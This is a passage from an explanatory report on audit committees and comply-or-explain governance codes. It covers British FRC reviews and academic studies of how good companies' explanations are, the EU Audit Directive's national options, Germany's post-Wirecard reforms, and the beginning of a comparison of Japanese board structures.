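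But better auditors do not make directors more accountable. According to the CPIA, directors who fail in their reporting duties generally face consequences only if they are chartered accountants, and rarely even then. Claire Lindridge of the accountancy body ACCA told Hinks it was hard to see how powers to deal with directors who lack integrity could harm growth. McDougall's letter does not address this point and gives no figures for the costs the Bill would have imposed. Jonathan Geldart, who leads the Institute of Directors, thought the government should have refined the package instead of scrapping all of it.

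Investors objected too. Pensions Expert reported that Pensions UK and an investor campaign on governance both called the decision disappointing. Their view carries some weight because comply or explain relies on investors to discipline boards, and some of them were asking for a regulator to help.

### Who can act on a bad statement

A company that publishes no compliance statement, or discloses a departure from the code without giving a reason, has broken the listing rules. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can fine or publicly censure the company and can fine a director who was knowingly involved.

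A poor explanation is much harder to punish. The listing rules require a company to give its reasons but do not require those reasons to be good. Principle C of the 2024 Code calls for a "clear explanation" of any departure, and a company cannot opt out of a principle. The FCA could therefore perhaps act on an explanation that nobody can understand, but it would have more difficulty acting on one that is clear but weak.

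The Code leaves that judgement to investors. They may challenge an explanation that does not convince them, but they should not judge it mechanically. Flockhart (2026), in *Corporate Reporting*, mentions concerns that some investors prefer full compliance to an arrangement that suits the company. Under the Code, directors should also stand for re-election every year, and a company should respond publicly when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation. Both are provisions, so a company can depart from them as well. The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year and advises companies on how to improve, but it cannot fine a board for a weak explanation.

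The auditor may notice if a company falsely claims to comply. The listing rules require the company to have its auditor review the parts of the statement on Provisions 24 to 29, and on Provision 6 (whistleblowing), before publication. Claims about the audit committee therefore get more scrutiny than most claims about the Code. But the listing rules do not require the auditor to mention the review or its outcome in the audit report, whereas under the 1992 scheme the auditor was to point out an undisclosed departure.

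The FCA can treat a false statement as a breach of the listing rules. The FCA's *Corporate Governance* gives companies observations and suggestions on governance reporting, based on annual reports for 2016 to 2018. Investors who lose money by relying on a false statement can also sue the company under the 2000 Act, but only if a senior person at the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. They would find it hard to show that a sentence about the audit committee's membership caused their loss. ARGA could have pursued directors for serious reporting failures without waiting for an investor to sue.

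## What British companies write when they depart from the Code

Investors depend largely on a British company's annual report to judge its departures from the Code. Each year the FRC reads the reports of a random sample of 100 companies that follow the Code, from the FTSE 100 down to companies too small for the FTSE 350. In these samples, 73 companies disclosed at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The number rose to 39 in the first review under the 2024 Code, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

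### Why the number fell and then rose

Some of this movement is chance, because the sample changes every year. Two random samples of 100 companies would often differ by five or ten even if companies' behaviour had not changed. The step from 28 to 25 therefore means little. The drop of 35 between 2023 and 2024 is far too large to be chance. The rise of 14 in 2026 is borderline, since a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in thirty.

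Most of the fall came from Provision 38 of the 2018 Code, which recommended that executives' pension contributions match those of the workforce. Most companies in the FRC's 2020 sample had not done this for all their directors, often because existing contracts provided for higher contributions. As companies moved away from those contracts, departures from the provision became rare, and by 2025 only three companies in the sample reported one. The FRC counts companies with at least one departure, so a company that had departed only on pensions dropped out of the count once it complied. The FRC also noted smaller declines in 2024 for other provisions, including the one on audit committee membership.

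Concealment does not seem to explain the fall in reported departures, at least for departures that an outsider can detect by reading the annual report. In 2024 the FRC still found a few undisclosed departures, on chair tenure and pensions, but far fewer than the year before. The false claims of full compliance in the 2020 sample had given good reason to worry about concealment. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) mentions a company that did not acknowledge a departure even though its chair had sat on the board for more than 20 years. Other companies claimed to follow the provisions on describing the work of their board committees but left out some of the points those provisions list.

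The new Code is probably not the main cause of the rise in 2026. The most common departures that year concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance, and companies were already departing from provisions on all three under the 2018 Code. Small companies departed slightly more often than large ones, so a change in the mix of company sizes could explain part of the rise. Mark Babington, an executive director of the FRC, presented the figures as showing companies "making active use" of the Code's flexibility. He may be right, but a borderline rise in one year is weak evidence for that.

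The count also depends on what the FRC treats as a departure. Under the FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), an audit committee that follows only the relevant points of the Minimum Standard still complies with Provision 25, as long as the annual report makes clear which points it followed. Only a committee that ignores the whole standard departs from the Code. The FRC's total therefore excludes some real choices about the auditor.

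In a separate survey with similar results, the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 69% of 216 FTSE 350 companies claimed full compliance in 2025, up from 65% in 2024. The rest had at least one departure to explain.

Older studies suggest that departures usually jump when the Code becomes stricter and then decline as companies adapt. In the late 1990s the Combined Code replaced the Cadbury code and added new demands. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) found that more than 90% of the companies in its sample departed from at least one of eight main provisions in 1998, but only 44% did in 2004. The cycle started again after a major revision in 2003. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) found that 75% of the FTSE 350 companies in its sample departed from the Code in 2004/5, and 47% in 2011/12. Departures from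 the pension provision followed the same pattern after 2018.

### The FRC's five tests

The FRC set out what makes a good explanation in 2021 and updated its guidance in March 2026. A company should describe the background, name the provision it departs from, and give a convincing rationale for what it does instead. It should also consider the risks of the alternative, describe how it reduces them, and state whether and when it intends to comply. The explanation should be understandable and persuasive.

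The FRC's 2025 review includes two paraphrased explanations of the same kind of departure, which show how the tests work. Provision 21 recommended that a board have an outside reviewer assess its performance at least every three years. One company used an internal questionnaire instead. It explained that the questionnaire was anonymous, which it thought was enough to get honest answers.

This explanation is easy to understand but fails the other tests. It omits the background, including when an outsider last reviewed the board and why none did so this time. The rationale justifies making the questionnaire anonymous but doesn't justify doing without an outsider. The company mentions no risks, although directors who assess themselves have an obvious reason to be generous, and it gives no date for the next external review.

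In the stronger example, a company wrote that an external review had been due in 2021. The board's membership had changed a great deal over three years, and each year the nomination committee, which oversees board appointments, had decided that an external review would be of limited use. The company had carried out internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024, using a survey from an outside firm. It said the board would decide during 2025 how to conduct the next review.

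The company makes its background and rationale clear and says what it did instead, but its explanation does not meet all five tests. It names no risk, and it promises only to decide on the method, not to hold an external review. Its reasoning is also debatable, because a board with many new members might benefit more than most from an outside opinion. Investors can at least raise that objection, because the company gave dates and a reason, whereas the company with the questionnaire gave them almost nothing to challenge.

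The FRC has softened the tests since 2021, when it expected companies to address all five. In the 2026 version it calls them "a helpful checklist" and lets companies decide how far each one matters. It also dropped its warnings that shareholders' support for a departure does not make up for a poor explanation, and that a company with an indefinite departure must explain it afresh every year. The FRC has become more enthusiastic about departures too, and now describes an explanation as "evidence of better governance than tick box compliance". That can be true of a good explanation, but the FRC's own reviews contain many bad ones.

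### How good the explanations are

In the harshest review, from 2020, the FRC identified 74 departures in its sample and judged only four of the explanations to be high quality. Sixteen companies disclosed that their chair had not been independent on appointment, and none explained this satisfactorily. Three years later the FRC still found unexplained departures and boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any company's report. In a passage quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the FRC complained that some companies said only when they would comply.

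In 2024 some companies explained one departure and ignored another, or said that they had fixed the problem but not how it had arisen. The FRC also looked at what companies said about when they would comply again. Eleven had returned to compliance during the year, three gave a date, three promised to comply without giving a date, and nine gave no indication.

Assessments since then have been mixed. The FRC (2025) announced that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations. A year later it called their quality inconsistent and still in need of improvement. It is hard to tell how much has changed since 2020, because the 2020 review included a count of good explanations, while the 2024 and 2025 reviews offer examples and general judgements instead. The FRC also has an interest in the answer, since it writes the Code and promotes its flexibility.

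Academics have less at stake, and several have read large numbers of explanations and sorted them into categories. Their most recent data come from 2011/12, so they do not show whether explanations have improved since 2020, but they do show how persistent the problem is.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues checked 1,286 annual reports from 245 non-financial FTSE 350 companies, covering 1998 to 2004, against eight provisions and found 1,576 departures. They counted an explanation as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, and as general if it did not. In 1998, for example, the engineering group BBA had not chosen a senior independent director, a non-executive to whom shareholders can take concerns about the chair. BBA explained that three non-executives had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle, which counted as specific. Reuters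 wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present", which counted as general.

These categories are easy for others to apply, but they are generous to companies, because an explanation could count as specific even if the reason was commercially unconvincing. Companies still did badly, giving no reason for 17% of departures although the rules required one. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, also reports frequent use of standard explanations.

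Shrives and Brennan looked at more than the content of the reason. They assessed explanations on seven characteristics:

- where in the annual report the explanation appears
- whether it names the provision and describes the departure
- whether the company seems to have copied it
- its length
- how hard it is to read
- how specific it is
- whether the auditor commented on the company's compliance

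They applied these to 438 explanations from 2004/5 and 208 from 2011/12. Presentation improved between the two periods. The share of companies that both named the provision and described the departure rose from 36% to 58%, and the average explanation grew from 74 words to 87. The substance did not improve, as the share of specific explanations slipped from 45% to 40%. Explanations from the largest 100 companies became more specific, while those from the next 250 became less so. The explanations also remained hard to read, averaging about 23 in both periods on the Flesch readability scale, where standard English scores 60 or more.

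The test for copying was less conclusive. Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the jobs of chair and chief executive through plagiarism-detection software. Twelve partly matched other companies' reports, but mostly because both companies had repeated phrases from the Code. Shrives and Brennan acknowledge that their categories for length are somewhat arbitrary. They also left out every company that claimed full compliance, so their figures omit any departures those companies hid.

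Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, compared statements published in 2006 by 129 large companies in Britain and 128 in Germany. They drew their categories of explanation from the statements instead of starting with a definition of a good explanation. Two of them read 50 passages separately and compared the categories they had each come up with. The two then tested the agreed list on another 100 passages and coded the rest of the 708 departures independently. This is a careful way to find out what kinds of reason companies give, but it cannot show whether the reasons are true.

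The table compares the results of the three studies.

| Study | Sample | No reason, or an inadequate one | General or empty reason | Reason specific to the company's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | UK, 1998–2004 | 17% | About 60% for most provisions | About 20% for most provisions |
| Shrives and Brennan | UK, 2004/5 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Shrives and Brennan | UK, 2011/12 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
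| Seidl and colleagues | UK, 2006 | 15% | 9% | About 50% |
| Seidl and colleagues | Germany, 2006 | Almost 40% | 9% | About 20% |

The rows for Seidl and colleagues do not add up to 100% because some companies described their alternative without justifying it, and others objected to the provision itself. The differences between the British rows are not reliable evidence of a trend. Shrives and Brennan found specific reasons far more often than the earlier study by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, although both covered many of the same companies in neighbouring years. Part of the gap is probably due to coding, since Shrives and Brennan accepted details such as directors' names and years of service as signs of a specific explanation, while the earlier study looked for verifiable circumstances that could justify the departure. On either standard, half or more of the explanations gave investors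 no specific reason.

The contrast with Germany is less damning than it looks, because German law at the time required companies only to disclose departures, although the German code also recommended explaining them. The German sample also included much smaller companies. Twenty-nine of the 128 German companies departed from the recommendation to have an audit committee, and small companies often explained that their supervisory boards, many with only three members, were too small to divide into committees. This was one of the better reasons in the study, and the kind of case for which the Cadbury Committee had wanted flexibility.

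The 30 largest British companies most often explained a departure by objecting to the provision itself, which they did in five of 18 cases. Seidl and colleagues point out that such objections do not fit the original purpose of comply or explain, because the company is arguing that the rule is wrong, not that it is unsuitable for that company. But the objections can help the people who write the code. British companies persistently put their chairs on the remuneration committee, which sets executives' pay, despite the code, and the code eventually changed to allow it.

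### What investors do with explanations

Comply or explain relies on investors to tell good explanations from bad ones. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *“Comply or Explain”*, suspected that many investors look at the share price instead, because that is much easier than comparing the Code's provisions with a company's alternatives. They studied FTSE 100 companies that departed from the Code year after year and found what they call a prima facie link between share price performance and investors' tolerance of departures. According to Shrives and Brennan, the sample had only 18 companies and the analysis of the explanations was unsystematic. The study therefore offers a plausible hypothesis but does not test it well.

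The supermarket chain Morrison, which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues describe, fits the hypothesis well. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors and no audit committee. It wrote that the board as a whole monitored internal controls and kept its relationship with the auditors objective and professional. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. Then it bought its rival Safeway, and in July 2004 it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. By September 2005 Morrison had appointed five non-executive directors. Shareholders eventually enforced the Code by pressing for compliance rather than a better explanation, but only after losses that better oversight might have helped to prevent.

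Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found a similar pattern across their sample. Companies rarely improved a poor explanation, and most repeated it for years before switching to full compliance. Only one company that stopped complying gave a specific, verifiable reason that was not temporary. If investors had been demanding better explanations, some companies should have moved from general reasons to specific ones, but they did not.

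Investors may have lost money by paying so little attention. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared two imaginary portfolios, one of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing, and one of companies that departed with a general reason or none. The first returned 5% a year more than the second, and the gap exceeded 12% after adjusting for company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. They conclude that a poor explanation can be a sign of a badly run company, and that share prices did not fully reflect this.

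A gap of 12% a year is suspiciously large for information that anybody could read in an annual report. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and they admit that this was likely to matter. Better explanations also may not have caused the higher returns, since well-run companies may simply write better reports.

### Why boilerplate persists

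Companies told the FRC that they fear investors will vote against them if they disclose a departure. Many institutional investors take voting recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that analyse the resolutions at shareholder meetings, and the FRC said in 2024 that some of these firms base their policies on compliance with the Code. *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), by the proxy adviser ISS, disputes the implication that the firm's approach is mechanical. It describes the approach as policy-based, but says that companies can have good reasons for unusual arrangements and that ISS's recommendations often depend on the quality of the explanation. Even if this is accurate, complying is still safer, because a company that departs from the Code has to persuade the adviser that its reasons are good.

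Investors also have limited time. A fund with shares in several hundred companies cannot easily investigate whether one chair's experience justifies a tenth year on the board, but it can check for compliance in seconds. In a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, quoted by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box. A company that expects either response has little reason to write a careful explanation.

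Legal caution probably adds to this, although none of the studies measures it. A detailed explanation contains factual claims that could turn out to be false, and a false statement in an annual report can lead to trouble with the regulator or investors. A company that writes only that its board "believes" an arrangement serves shareholders' interests takes very little risk. Explaining the departure privately to large shareholders also carries legal risks, because it gives relevant information to some investors and not others.

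Weak explanations rarely had consequences. In Shrives and Brennan's two samples, no auditor raised a concern about any company's compliance with the Code. Auditors had to review what companies disclosed about nine provisions, including the one on audit committees, but they did not have to judge the explanations. Some auditors did not even refer to the right version of the Code. Shrives and Brennan suggest that companies set out their departures in a table, with columns for the reason, how the alternative still ensures good governance, and any plan to comply. They also want auditors or the FRC to check that the table is complete. This check would be cheap and would catch missing reasons, but a company could still fill the table with boilerplate.

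Companies write little about their departures from the Code because they think investors care only about compliance, which leaves investors with little else to look at. The FRC (2026) acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, and that some companies declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would suit them better. It asks investors and proxy advisers to treat well-explained departures as a good sign. The request is addressed to the right people, but it isn't binding, and investors will have a reason to agree to it when most explanations are worth reading.

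### The case for compliance as success

Another view is that a successful code should produce few departures and few good explanations, because almost every company should follow a recommendation that suits almost all of them. Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, made this argument in a speech reported in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (Hinks, 2015). In 2014, 94% of companies complied with all, or all but one or two, of the Code's provisions, and Bischoff thought that flexibility had allowed the Code to set more demanding standards than hard rules could. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), like Baroness Hogg, gives the early spread of independent audit committees in Britain as an example.

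Share returns provide some evidence for this view. *The UK Code of Corporate Governance*, a study of FTSE 350 companies from 2000 to 2003, found that companies that complied with more of the Code earned higher shareholder returns. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between companies that complied and those that did not, though the quality of the explanation did matter in their data.

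Comply or explain is harder to justify for a provision that nearly every company should follow, because the option to explain then mostly benefits companies with no good reason to depart. To decide when the option is worth keeping, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues propose comparing how often companies give a specific reason for departing from a provision with how often they give none. This measure could apply to any comply-or-explain rule. By this measure, flexibility was worth least for the provisions on the minimum share of non-executives on the board, the number of independent directors and the membership of the remuneration committee. More than 95% of companies already met the first two, so making them compulsory would have required few companies to change.

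Explanations about audit committee membership were among the best, with companies giving a specific reason considerably more often than no reason. This supports flexibility, but the provision has changed since. The 1998 Combined Code recommended only that a majority of members be independent, while the current Code recommends that all of them be. The reasons for departing also now seem mostly short-term, as in most of the nine cases from 2025. Typically a director leaves unexpectedly and the committee falls short until the board finds a replacement.

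A mandate can deal with such temporary departures by giving companies time to comply. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues make this point about temporary departures in general, and the American rule includes a grace period. The option to explain matters more to a company that wants to depart permanently, for example by giving its largest shareholder a seat on the committee. In Britain, the law requires even that company's committee to have a majority of independent members, so the company can use the option only for the remaining seats.

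## The European Union: a directive with options, and Germany's change after Wirecard

The legal minimum beneath Britain's code began as Article 41 of the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Audit Directive. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, whereas a regulation, such as the EU AI Act, binds companies directly. The Audit Directive requires every public-interest entity to have an audit committee, but it gives governments so many options that listed companies in Stockholm and Warsaw can have quite different duties.

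### From one independent member to a majority

Under the 2006 text, an audit committee needed only one independent member, who also had to be competent in accounting or auditing. The EU rewrote the article, now Article 39, in 2014 as part of a wider reform of auditing after the financial crisis.

| Matter | Article 41 (2006) | Article 39 (since 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | One member | A majority of members, and the chair |
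| Competence in accounting or auditing | The independent member | Any one member |
| Knowledge of the company's sector | No requirement | The members as a whole |
| Choice of auditor | The committee makes a recommendation to the board | The committee also runs the selection |
| Controls | The committee monitors internal control and risk management in general | The committee monitors them as they affect financial reporting |

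Most of these changes made the rule stricter, but two loosened it. The expert no longer has to be independent, so the one member who understands the accounts can have close ties to the company. The committee's compulsory work on controls also became narrower, although a national code can cover more, as the British one does.

The 2014 reform also lets governments exempt an audit committee from the independence requirements if all its members sit on the company's board, which can undo the reform's main achievement. FEE's *Option Table*, a guide by the European accountants' federation to the choices open to governments, lists this option as new. The option suits two-tier boards, where nobody on the supervisory board is a manager, but the wording also covers single boards. Since most audit committees consist entirely of board members, a country that uses the option can have lawful committees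 with no independent members. The 2006 text required at least one, unless the company used an exemption or an equivalent body.

The auditor has some protection that does not depend on the committee. Under the current European Union text, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement over accounting treatment does not qualify. A finance director who wants to count a doubtful £50 million debt in full therefore cannot have the auditor removed for objecting. But the company can still decline to reappoint the audit firm when its term ends, so it matters a great deal who runs the selection.

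### What governments may change

Article 39 lets a government allow or require a company to go without an audit committee if another body performs equivalent functions under national law. The company must disclose what that body is and who sits on it. The SEC's rule for kansayaku boards also accepts an equivalent body, but it sets conditions to keep executives off it. The directive leaves such matters to national law, so each government judges whether a body it designed is equivalent.

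A government can also let the whole board do the audit committee's work in small and medium-sized companies and those with a low market value. If an executive chairs the board, someone else must chair it while it does this work. A further clause lets governments do much the same for larger companies whose audit committee would have been part of the board anyway.

Governments may also exempt the same four classes of entity that Britain does, including investment funds and some subsidiaries. Only companies that exist to issue asset-backed securities have to explain publicly why they have no committee, and the directive makes no one responsible for judging their reasons. The lack of review probably does little harm, because a typical issuer only holds a pool of loans and passes the repayments on to investors, so one standard sentence may be an honest explanation.

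The *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), which the research organisations Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics wrote for the European Commission, records the choices that governments made. The table shows how the study classifies the 27 member states.

| National rule on the form of the committee | Member states |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone committee compulsory for all public-interest entities | Bulgaria, Czechia, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, Poland |
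| Stand-alone committee compulsory for some of them | Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Spain |
| Committee must be part of the board | Belgium, Slovenia |
| Committee coincides with the company's supervisory body | Italy |
| Company may choose between a stand-alone committee and a committee of the board | Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |

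Member states also differ within these groups. Sweden lets the whole board act as the audit committee in public-interest entities of any size. Austria and Slovakia extended the duty to large companies that are not public-interest entities. Poland generally requires a stand-alone committee but lets the boards of smaller companies do its work instead. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands adopted all four exemptions, while twelve other member states adopted some of them.

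Governments can also change who is covered. Sixteen have added to the EU's basic categories of listed companies, banks and insurers. Pension funds are the most common addition, while Slovakia includes its state railways and the Netherlands includes scientific research institutions. According to Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics, the different lists have caused trouble for corporate groups that operate across borders, especially over when they must change auditors and which other services an auditor may sell them.

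The map is less certain for some countries than for others. It relies on reports by national legal experts and on a questionnaire that the authorities of Croatia, Cyprus and Estonia did not answer. The German and Swedish authorities chose not to review the reports on their countries. The entry for Germany appears to describe its law before the 2021 change.

### How well the committees do their work

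The Commission has to report regularly on the audit market, including the performance of audit committees. It had little evidence for its first report, in 2017, in which it lamented that most national audit regulators had very little experience of monitoring committees, as the International Accounting Bulletin noted.

The third report, the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024), contains much more evidence, mostly from the committees themselves. National regulators sent a questionnaire to 1,506 committees, and about 60% replied, from 23 member states. More than 95% of respondents said they were in charge of choosing the auditor, up from 87% in the previous survey. Of the companies that held a tender, 90% had invited at least two audit firms.

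The answers about how tenders are run are less reassuring. About 35% of committees had not specifically considered the ban on shutting out smaller audit firms. In 87% of tenders, the company sent the documents only to firms it had selected, and about a quarter of those tenders went only to the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

Committees also have to check that the auditor is independent. EU law caps an audit firm's fees for other permitted services to a public-interest entity at 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. Only about a third of committees had reviewed the company's calculation of this cap. About 12% had not examined the services the auditor provided, and 2% had done nothing to monitor the auditor's independence. Where committees had a say in approving such services, they withheld approval in only 2% of cases. That refusal rate is hard to interpret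 because an auditor who expects a refusal may not ask.

Private access to the auditor was one of the Cadbury Committee's main reasons for wanting audit committees. In the European survey, 77% of committees had met the auditor more than once with managers present, but only 36% had done so without them. 17% had used a regulator's inspection findings to judge the audit. Over half said that no findings existed or that they had no access to them, and 30% had not asked.

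The survey is weak evidence for the European Commission's conclusion that committees had generally improved. The previous survey went to 2,770 committees and included Britain, so the two groups differ, and careless committees are probably less likely than diligent ones to return a questionnaire from their regulator. The admissions of neglect are more informative, because a committee has no obvious reason to report falsely that it neglected a legal duty. The true rates of neglect are therefore likely to be at least as high as those reported.

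### Little appetite for new rules

The EU has not changed the core of Article 39 since 2014. A 2022 directive gave audit committees additional work on sustainability reports, though governments may assign this work to the whole board or another body instead. A further amendment to the Audit Directive in February 2026 did not change the article.

In a September 2025 speech, the EU's financial services commissioner saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules or to internal control and corporate governance (Albuquerque, 2025, *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*). She wanted to spare companies extra burdens and uncertainty, and cited feedback that the 2014 reform had improved audit quality, auditors' independence and competition.

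That feedback is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 2022 study collected the views of 138 audit committees, from about 8% of the companies it contacted. It concluded from its wider data that the reform had not affected competition as intended. In the larger 2024 survey, only 12% of committees that had changed auditors rated the effect as positive. About half said it was too early to tell or had made no assessment.

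Albuquerque did see a case for better supervision of audit firms. Only some national regulators can search premises and seize documents, and some have too few experienced staff to inspect enough audits. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), which coordinates them, has no legal authority or budget of its own. The Commission consulted on the problem in spring 2026. The committee discussed its response in March (CEAOB, 2026), and Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* dates the consultation to April. Accountancy Europe, as FEE is now called, thought a legislative proposal was possible in the second half of the year. The plan concerns the regulators of audit firms, although the 2024 report had also suggested stronger and more uniform oversight of audit committees.

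### A compulsory duty to explain

The EU also has a comply-or-explain rule, separate from its audit committee mandate. Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Accounting Directive, requires a listed company to publish a corporate governance statement each year. If the company departs from the governance code that applies to it, it must say which parts it departs from and why. If it decides not to refer to any provision of a code, it must also explain why.

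National bodies, not the EU, write the codes. A company can choose not to follow their recommendations, but it must publish the statement unless national law exempts it. The auditor checks that the company has given an explanation but does not have to assess its quality. As in Britain, shareholders judge that.

The Commission had already ordered a study of how well such rules worked, led by the governance consultancy RiskMetrics and published in 2009. According to GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary by the Belgian directors' institute, the researchers examined explanations from 270 listed companies in 18 member states and ran two surveys, one of directors' institutes and business associations and the other of shareholders. In more than 60% of departures, the company gave no reason or one too general or limited to be sufficient. An average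 of 15 companies per country is too few to rank the countries, but the overall result resembles those of the British studies.

The same study found that regulators and institutional shareholders widely supported comply or explain, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009), a blog post from the week the study was published. Shareholders supported the system even though most of the information they received was inadequate. They may value being able to object when something goes wrong, even if they seldom read the statements before then, or they may have feared legislation more. The study also found that many member states did too little to monitor how companies applied their codes.

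The Commission responded in April 2014 with a Recommendation on the quality of explanations. A company should describe how it has departed from each provision of the code, give its reasons, and explain how it reached the decision. If the departure is temporary, the company should say when it expects to comply. If it has adopted an alternative, it should explain how this serves the purpose of the original provision. Most of this resembles the tests the FRC later set for British companies. Asking how the company reached its decision is a useful addition, because a departure that the independent directors examined and approved deserves more trust than one the chief executive proposed and nobody discussed.

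But an EU recommendation is not binding, and a company that ignores this one does not have to explain why. Six years later, ecoDa (2020), the European confederation of directors' associations, was still calling for continuous improvement in how companies applied the approach. It was also surveying how each country monitored and enforced its code.

### Wirecard

Germany relied on comply or explain for the audit committee. Its governance code recommended that the supervisory board form one. German company law required both boards of a listed company to publish an annual declaration of conformity with the code and, from 2009, to give reasons for any departure. The law allowed most supervisory boards to do the committee's work themselves, as the Audit Directive permits. A listed company without an audit committee could therefore comply with both German and EU law, as long as it disclosed and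 explained the departure.

Wirecard, an electronic payments processor based near Munich, went without an audit committee for years. It still had none in September 2018, when it joined the DAX, then an index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. A company of its size, with subsidiaries and partners on several continents, could not easily have justified this with the usual excuse of small German companies that the supervisory board was too small to divide.

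Wirecard's supervisory board formed an audit committee in 2019. That year the *Financial Times* published a series of reports questioning the company's accounts, and in October Wirecard appointed KPMG to carry out a special audit. Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from payments that partner companies, mostly in Asia and the Middle East, supposedly processed on its behalf. Trustees were supposed to hold the proceeds in bank accounts for Wirecard.

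KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue from these partners between 2016 and 2018 existed, because it lacked documents and some of the people who could have supplied them did not cooperate. It also lacked adequate evidence of the money in the trustee accounts. An auditor with a special mandate and six months to work could not verify business that had appeared in audited accounts for years, though this did not prove fraud.

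In June 2020 EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in two Philippine banks. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June. EY had approved the accounts for the preceding years.

### The law of 2021

Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG, by its German initials), most of which took effect in July 2021. The act now requires the supervisory board of a public-interest entity to have an audit committee. A board with only three members serves as the committee itself, which accommodates the small boards for which the old flexibility had made the most sense.

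The Act also requires one member of the supervisory board to be an expert in accounting and a different member to be an expert in auditing. Previously, one expert in either field was enough. Article 39 still requires only one competent member.

Other provisions give the committee better access to information. Any member can, through the chair, question the heads of departments relevant to its work, such as internal audit, without first going through the management board. Managers normally have to leave when the committee consults the auditor. Listed companies must also have an appropriate and effective system of internal control and risk management, a requirement that in Britain is still largely left to the Code.

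The Act did not require a majority of the committee to be independent, an omission the directive allows. The German code still only recommends that the chair be independent. A German company must now have an audit committee rather than explain why it has none, but it can still appoint a chair who is not independent if it explains why, and its shareholders still decide whether the reason is good enough.

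### Would an earlier mandate have helped?

A compulsory audit committee might have helped, mainly because Wirecard would have had one for about a decade before it collapsed if Germany had required it when first implementing the Audit Directive. A small group with a specific duty to question the auditor might have asked why trustees held so much of the company's cash, and whether the auditor had obtained confirmation directly from the banks. A full supervisory board can ask the same questions, but it has many other things to discuss, and no particular member is at fault if nobody asks. The special audit also began in the same year as the committee, which is some evidence that having one helped.

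The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Newspaper reports in 2019 put the supervisory board under pressure that would have been hard to resist with or without a committee. The committee also did not stop the fraud, which continued for another year, and the company collapsed only when its regular auditor could not confirm the cash.

A compulsory committee could also have been weak. German law already required an expert on the supervisory board. A mandate alone would have let Wirecard appoint its existing supervisory board members to the committee, and the directive would not have forced Germany to require most of them to be independent. These members would have seen much the same documents as before. If managers present false evidence and the auditor accepts it, an audit committee has little chance of finding out unless an employee or an outsider raises the alarm.

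An earlier mandate therefore probably would not have prevented the fraud, but it might have ended it sooner if the committee had included people who understood auditing and could question staff without the management board's help. Germany added both features in 2021, and they seem more likely to matter in a future case than a requirement merely to have a committee.

Wirecard makes a stronger case against comply or explain than for any particular mandate. Outsiders could see that the company had no audit committee, and shareholders are supposed to challenge that kind of departure from a code. They still bought enough shares for Wirecard to enter the DAX. A mandate would at least not have relied on shareholders to notice the missing committee.

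## Japan: a choice of board structures, and an explanation rule that became law

Japanese law requires every large listed company to have a body that monitors its directors and its accounts, and a company cannot avoid this by explaining why it has none. It may choose among three types of body without justifying its choice. Comply or explain applies mainly to the rest of the board, especially to how many directors come from outside the company. One of these explanation rules has since become a mandate.

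### Three monitoring bodies

The traditional body is the kansayaku board, which the SEC accepted in 2003 as a substitute for an audit committee. Two newer structures replace the kansayaku with directors. The table follows Kanda (2024), *Japan's Audit & Supervisory Board Member System*.

| Structure | Who sits on the monitoring body | Who elects them | Term | Vote on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
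| Kansayaku board | At least three kansayaku, who cannot be directors; at least half are outsiders and one works full-time | Shareholders | Four years | No |
| Three committees | At least three directors on the audit committee, most of them outside directors | The board, from among the directors | One year | Yes |
| Audit and supervisory committee | At least three directors, most of them outside directors | Shareholders, separately from the other directors | Two years | Yes |

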